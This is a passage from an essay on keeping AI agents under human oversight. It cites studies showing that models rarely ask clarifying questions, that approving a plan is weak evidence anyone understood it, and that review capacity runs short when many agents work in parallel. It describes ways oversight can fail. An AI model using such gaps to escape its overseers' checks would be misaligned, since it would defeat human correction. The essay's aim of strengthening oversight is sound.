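A human assistant who had heard about the meeting might ask whether the team still wanted the income section. Language models tend to ask such questions less often than people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations in which people taught, comforted or tried to persuade somebody, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of those people's replies. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the conversations about emotional problems, people asked a clarifying question in 3% of their turns and the model never did. Further tests suggested that training models on the answers people prefer makes them ask these questions and acknowledge what was said less often.

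In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people using AI assistants. They report that the assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns and the users in 6%. But users and assistants have different roles, and in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. A more telling difference is that users corrected AI assistants in 18% of their turns and human assistants in 3%, although the two sets of conversations involved different tasks.

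The same study includes a test with 1,740 real requests, some of which require a question before a good answer is possible. The models handled 96% of the clear requests properly, but asked the right kind of question in only 2% of the cases that needed one. A small Llama model's overall score rose to 54% when another program predicted trouble and prompted it to ask. The models without such help averaged 23%. This suggests that the models could ask but usually didn't. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

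Newer models do ask questions in at least some settings. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave three of them cases in which a person's plan and a robot's plan didn't match. On average, Mistral asked six questions, Qwen four and Gemma two, mostly about how the plans fitted the person's goals. These counts don't show whether the questions were useful, and the cases presented the mismatch to the models.

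In the survey example, the agent sees only one plan, and it is clear, complete and consistent, so even a model that is very good at questioning vague instructions has no reason to question it. A fixed question before each run, such as "has the team changed anything since Monday?", would work better because it doesn't depend on the agent suspecting a problem.

### Approval and understanding

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether letting people edit a plan before they approve it helps them find its mistakes. The study had 248 participants and used an agent based on GPT-3.5. The six tasks included booking a flight and paying a credit card bill, and the agent's first plan was faulty for three of them. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

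Taking part helped people repair faulty plans and execution errors, and it could improve the result. But it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the result. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled them. Participants who were more involved also had a higher mental load and were less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

Someone can approve a plan without knowing what the agent will do. In the experiment, the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step described two actions, the agent might leave one out even if the step was clearly written. The onboarding tutorial explained this rule, but a user of an ordinary agent may never learn such details.

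Mozannar and colleagues also tested help from a user, but a language model played the user. In one version, this simulated user had a solution written by a person for each of 162 questions, and the agent got more of them right with its help than alone. Part of this gain may not reflect better planning, because the simulated user answered the question itself whenever the agent failed to. The test also can't show how carefully a busy person would read a plan.

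Approval of a long plan doesn't show that anyone read it. Even a person who read every line of the survey plan on Monday approved it before the team changed its mind. The team could get better evidence by asking the approver, before showing the plan, which sections the questionnaire will have. Anyone who was at the meeting would say "sleep and work", and the mismatch with the written plan would be obvious. This resembles a readback, except that the person states the plan from memory instead of repeating what is on the screen.

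Questions can also give false reassurance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who answer an agent's clarifying questions feel understood and then check its work less, even when it contains errors. For example, after an agent asks five sensible questions about sleep, people may trust its work on income more than they should.

### Many agents and few readers

The pilots near Cali had minutes to find their mistake and couldn't stop the aircraft while they looked. A research team can usually pause its agents and lose almost nothing, but it doesn't have enough attention to decide when to pause them.

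If a three-hour run takes 15 minutes to review at the end, one person reviewing without a break can keep up with 12 agents. Twenty agents would produce five hours of reviewing every three hours. A three-minute check of each agent's plan at the start would take an hour for all twenty. If they all work from the same file, the team only has to check it once, but an outdated line in it would mislead every agent. The team might then take twenty matching results as confirmation, when they only show that the agents read the same file.

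The agents' output can also make the old plan look better supported. After the first run, the folder contains a plan, a questionnaire, analysis code and a report that all include income, and one transcript in which the team drops it. The next agent to read the folder may reasonably conclude that the team wants the section. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that repeated updating can increase a difference between people and agents instead of correcting it. Their paper is theoretical and has no measurements, but rereading a folder like this one is one way the difference could grow. They also point out that an agent may behave differently from one session to the next because its developer has updated the model or given it new tools, so the same file could lead to different work.

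There is little evidence on how people cope with several agents over time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three Magentic-UI tasks at once, some of which led to errors. Running several tasks is closer to daily use than supervising one, but each session lasted an hour, which gives a team little time to change its mind. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that few looked at how human-agent teams develop in the long run.

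When agents are faster, a delay in updating the file also leads to more runs on the old plan. If somebody writes up Tuesday's decision a day late, an agent that needs three hours per run can complete eight runs in the meantime, and one that needs 30 minutes can complete 48. The team could avoid most of this by editing the plan on a shared screen before the meeting ends. In the survey example, they would have to change both step 1 and the words "all three sections" in step 2. If they changed only step 1, the two steps would contradict each other, and the agent could at least ask about that.
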